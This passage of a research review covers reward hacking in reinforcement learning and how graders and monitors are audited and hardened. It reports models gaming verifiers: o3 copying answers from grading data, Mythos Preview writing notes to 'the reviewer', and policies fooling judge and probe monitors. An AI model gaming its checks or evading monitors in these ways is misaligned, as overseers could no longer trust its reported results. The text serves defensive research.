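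| Tool calls | Checks that the required fields exist, 87.4%; checks the tool's name, 74.8%; checks the values, 37.4%; rejects extra fields, 24.8%; rejects duplicate fields, 12.4%; requires an exact JSON object, 0% |
| Programs | Accepts printed output, 55%; requires the right return value, 26%; adds hidden tests, 0% |

These rates depend on the mixture of faults Ray chose. The tool-call rates are all close to multiples of one eighth, as we would expect if the eight kinds of fault were about equally common. The table therefore shows which check stops which fault, but not how often a policy would produce each fault.

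The planted bugs were easy to find. In 94 of 100 trials, a search that used only the rewards took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the lenient mathematics verifier accepted, and it took at most four in all 100. Ray also ran a simple learning algorithm that chose among response templates. Its average reward in mathematics reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its responses. Ray didn't train a language model, so the experiment can't show how quickly a language model would find these bugs.

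Ray also tested existing checkers on 60 wrong and 40 correct mathematics responses. Math-Verify accepted all the correct responses and 10 wrong ones that mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted only the 40 correct responses. Ray presents the drop from 50 accepted responses to 40 as a trade-off, but the stricter checker rejected no correct responses on this set. It could do so on a set with more unusual correct answers. A third checker rejected all 80 wrong tool calls in its test, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

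Developers can also test a grader by damaging a correct output. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks, for example by scaling the values or replacing them with "not a number", and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. Rajan had also told an AI agent to attack the graders. It finished four of these five tasks and failed on all four. Developers need both tests because an attacker looks for shortcuts, while damaged outputs reveal loose tolerances and values that the grader never checks.

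### Auditing a verifier for scientific tasks

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, tested a verifier for 3,000 tasks in which an agent writes a program to reproduce the output of existing software. The outputs include tables, sound and three-dimensional shapes, and many have several valid forms. They adjusted the verifier on 35,873 test outputs until it made no mistakes on them. They then froze it and tested it on 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, including 400 cases it should accept and 800 it should reject.

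The verifier wrongly accepted 3 cases and wrongly rejected 6, so it agreed with the researchers' labels 99.25% of the time. All six wrong rejections were three-dimensional shapes. The test contained only 24 valid shapes, so the verifier rejected a quarter of them despite its high overall agreement. Software describes a surface as a mesh of small flat pieces, and different meshes can describe the same surface. For example, we can cut a flat square into two triangles along either diagonal. The verifier compared points sampled from the surfaces and rejected some that were equivalent but had different meshes.

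Two of the three wrongly accepted answers were circuit outputs that were off by one but within the relative tolerance. The same fault let off-by-one answers pass when the key was 10,000 or more.

Two people also judged 200 of the cases without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Their final judgments differed from the verifier's on four cases, two in each direction, and from the researchers' labels on four. The labels are therefore no more reliable than the verifier, so the verifier's 99.25% agreement with them is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers made all 1,200 cases by altering reference outputs, so the error rates on agents' own attempts could differ.

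When Li and colleagues removed one of the checks on the tasks themselves, the comparison of outputs while building tasks, 8.0% of the resulting tasks were invalid. A model fine-tuned on successful attempts at these tasks scored 48.3% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 53.6% for the full method and 47.9% before training. The 5.3-point gap from the full method is surprisingly large for 8% of bad tasks, and differences in the amount of training data may explain part of it.

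### Scoring the policy's own responses

A developer can learn more from a short pilot run. Arunkumar and colleagues report that they could predict how training would fail from three measurements: the verifier's selection error, whether it scored too high or too low, and how often all its rewards in the pilot were equal. They showed this on only one task.

During the full run, the developer can regularly score a sample of the policy's responses with a stronger check that plays no part in the reward, such as a larger test suite, a better model or a person. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses at step 100 and the separate check accepts 56%, but by step 300 the figures are 80% and 54%. The reward has risen by 20 points while the policy has got slightly worse. Huang and colleagues discovered the single-symbol responses by comparing the reward with GPT-4o's marks. Moya and colleagues proved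 that the verifier's own records can't guarantee such a warning.

A sample of responses has to be large enough to catch uncommon hacks. One simple monitor in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. If one response in ten contains a hack, a sample of three will contain no hacks 73% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a sample of 50. Gupta and Joshi report that policies in this study took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that the researchers had planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. A clean sample early in training therefore doesn't rule out later hacking.

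The developer also needs new responses each time, because the verifier's error rates can change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a verifier that had no reference answers. As the model writing the responses became stronger, the share of wrong responses that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi still regard the effect as a hypothesis for verifiers with reference answers.

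### How a policy fools the separate check

If a developer subtracts reward from every response that a separate hacking check flags, the check becomes part of the reward, and the policy can learn to fool it too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They penalised hacks using one of two monitors, either a 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations).

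With either monitor, most of the ten runs still ended in hacking. Against the judge, the policy learned to make its hacks look legitimate. Without a monitor, 5% of hacks were followed by an explanation and 5% printed labelled test cases. With the judge, these shares rose to 29% and 21%. These features correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they explain little of its failure. Against the probe, the policy first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, the policy's internal activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of response.

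Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones that had access to the ground truth but gave some wrong verdicts at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Because the errors were random, the policy had no pattern to learn from them. With the 90% accurate monitor, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

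The researchers also trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs. It suppressed hacking well, but in seven new runs, changes in the policy's activations still lowered the probe's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have missed this loss of accuracy. If a monitor affects the reward, the developer therefore also needs a check that has no effect on the reward.

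Even a check outside the reward can fail if it has the same weaknesses as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that were trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict, and that learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality. In another study, the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Running code or asking a person is therefore more likely to reveal a shared mistake than adding a similar model.

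### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes these problems at a company that trains on many environments at once. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to raise a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, and changed the environments.

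By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

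People still had to decide what to do about each flag the automated monitors raised. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Other flawed environments went undetected. The number of environments can therefore grow beyond what both the monitors and the reviewers can handle.

Anthropic doesn't say how many environments it has, so we can't tell how much work a 10% flag rate created. It also gives no error rates for its monitors, no count of wrongly dismissed flags, and no breakdown of the problems, so the 10% is not an estimate of how many verifiers were exploitable. Anthropic believes its quality control is a major reason its released models are unlikely to engage in more dangerous reward-seeking. Its main evidence is a comparison with the model it trained on 80 environments known to be hackable, but that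 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the freeze or the reviews.

### Hardening the grader

A developer who finds an exploit can change the environment so that the exploit no longer works. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this with 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to filter a large log file, but it copied the answers from a folder of grading data it had found. The hardened environment removed access to that folder, protected the grading files, checked each step, rejected malformed output and randomised intermediate results.

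Across all models and tasks, these simple changes reduced the share of attempts with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Protecting the grader and checking the output format reduced exploits by 41.5% on their own, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%. However, Thaman detected exploits with fixed rules, which can miss new exploits. Thaman also tested finished models and didn't train any against the hardened graders.

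AI models can help harden verifiers. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used one model to attack a verifier, another to repair it, and a solver to confirm that an honest solution still passed. The attacker could read the verifier's code. On one task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so the attacker slowed down the reference program and received credit for a 93,862-fold speedup.

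The solver is needed because a repair can also block legitimate solutions. For one benchmark, Zhong and colleagues used a stored solution as the solver to save computation. The repairing model then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and nobody noticed during the repairs because the stored solution didn't load code that way.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added a separate grading sandbox that receives only the agent's output files. They used the small model GPT-5.6-Luna to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and then used the stronger Claude Opus 5 to attack them.

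| Version of the verifiers | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when the attacker can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Sandbox and one round of repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| The same, without checks on the repairs | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Sandbox and repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

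Repeated repair worked better than a single round because each repair exposed the next weakness. Without checks on the repairs, the verifier stopped more attacks but also rejected many more honest attempts. Even after repeated repair, most attacks succeeded when Opus 5 could read the verifier. A policy in training usually can't read the verifier, but it can make many more attempts.

### Repairing the tests

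For code, the repair is often an additional test. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that reportedly repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60, but Rajan has since withdrawn that result. Three of the tasks hadn't been hackable, and a language model had been used to judge whether the repairs worked. In a run that skipped the check against the reference patch, the model classified 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but only one of those repairs worked when Rajan ran the tests. The $3.60 run, which included that check, repaired two tasks, although a file error meant that most of its tests targeted the wrong patches.

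Rajan now counts a repair only if the new test accepts the reference patch and rejects the known wrong one when both are run. By this standard, 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set have a working test. This is much stronger evidence than having a model judge the repair, but each test is guaranteed to reject only the wrong patch it was checked against. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent about 50 minutes on each of the 480 tasks they repaired or retired by hand, yet some of the benchmark's tests still accept wrong patches.

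A developer can save work by repairing the worst test suites first, using Zhang's method of flagging leaky tests before training to find them. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites in that study removed about half of the false positives.

### Using a trusted verifier for some steps

If an accurate verifier costs too much to use at every training step, a developer can use it at some of them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this on its arithmetic task, so this repair has evidence from training, unlike Thaman's hardened graders. When a flaw would have caused a plateau, using the exact verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When a flaw would have caused a collapse, the exact verifier was needed on every second step.

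In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Once every response contains the trigger, GRPO learns only from the steps that use the exact verifier. If the developer later goes back to the flawed verifier alone, training can't correct new mistakes.

Each run had 500 steps with 256 responses per step, so using exact verdicts at every tenth step requires 12,800 of them per run, and using them at every second step requires 64,000. For arithmetic problems, these verdicts cost almost nothing. The same numbers of verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6, which is not an exact verifier, would cost about $1,700 and $8,500 at the price of its medical grading in the comparison of cheap judges.

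### What to report, and what nobody has tested

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting the following.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version and settings, how it extracts answers, what share of responses it can process, and which grader produced the final scores |
| Errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, whether errors are random or systematic, and the results of attacks on judging models |
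| Training | A trusted check's score beside the training reward, the final and best checkpoints, success with one and several attempts, and variation between runs |
| Evaluation | Results for more than one model family, random and format-only rewards for comparison, and benchmarks newer than the model |
| Rewards without labels | The accuracy of the rewards as well as the accuracy of the majority labels |
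| Data | An audit of the reference answers, and the released verdicts and code |

A review of 58 studies found no repair shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Noise correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question or response, while judge hardening targets responses that fool a particular judge. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Wong and colleagues have since tested monitors in three environments, but with a single 4-billion-parameter model.

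Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for agents, but no studies of how errors in those verifiers affect training. We therefore don't know whether the exploit rate would stay as low as 0.8% if a policy were trained against Thaman's hardened graders.
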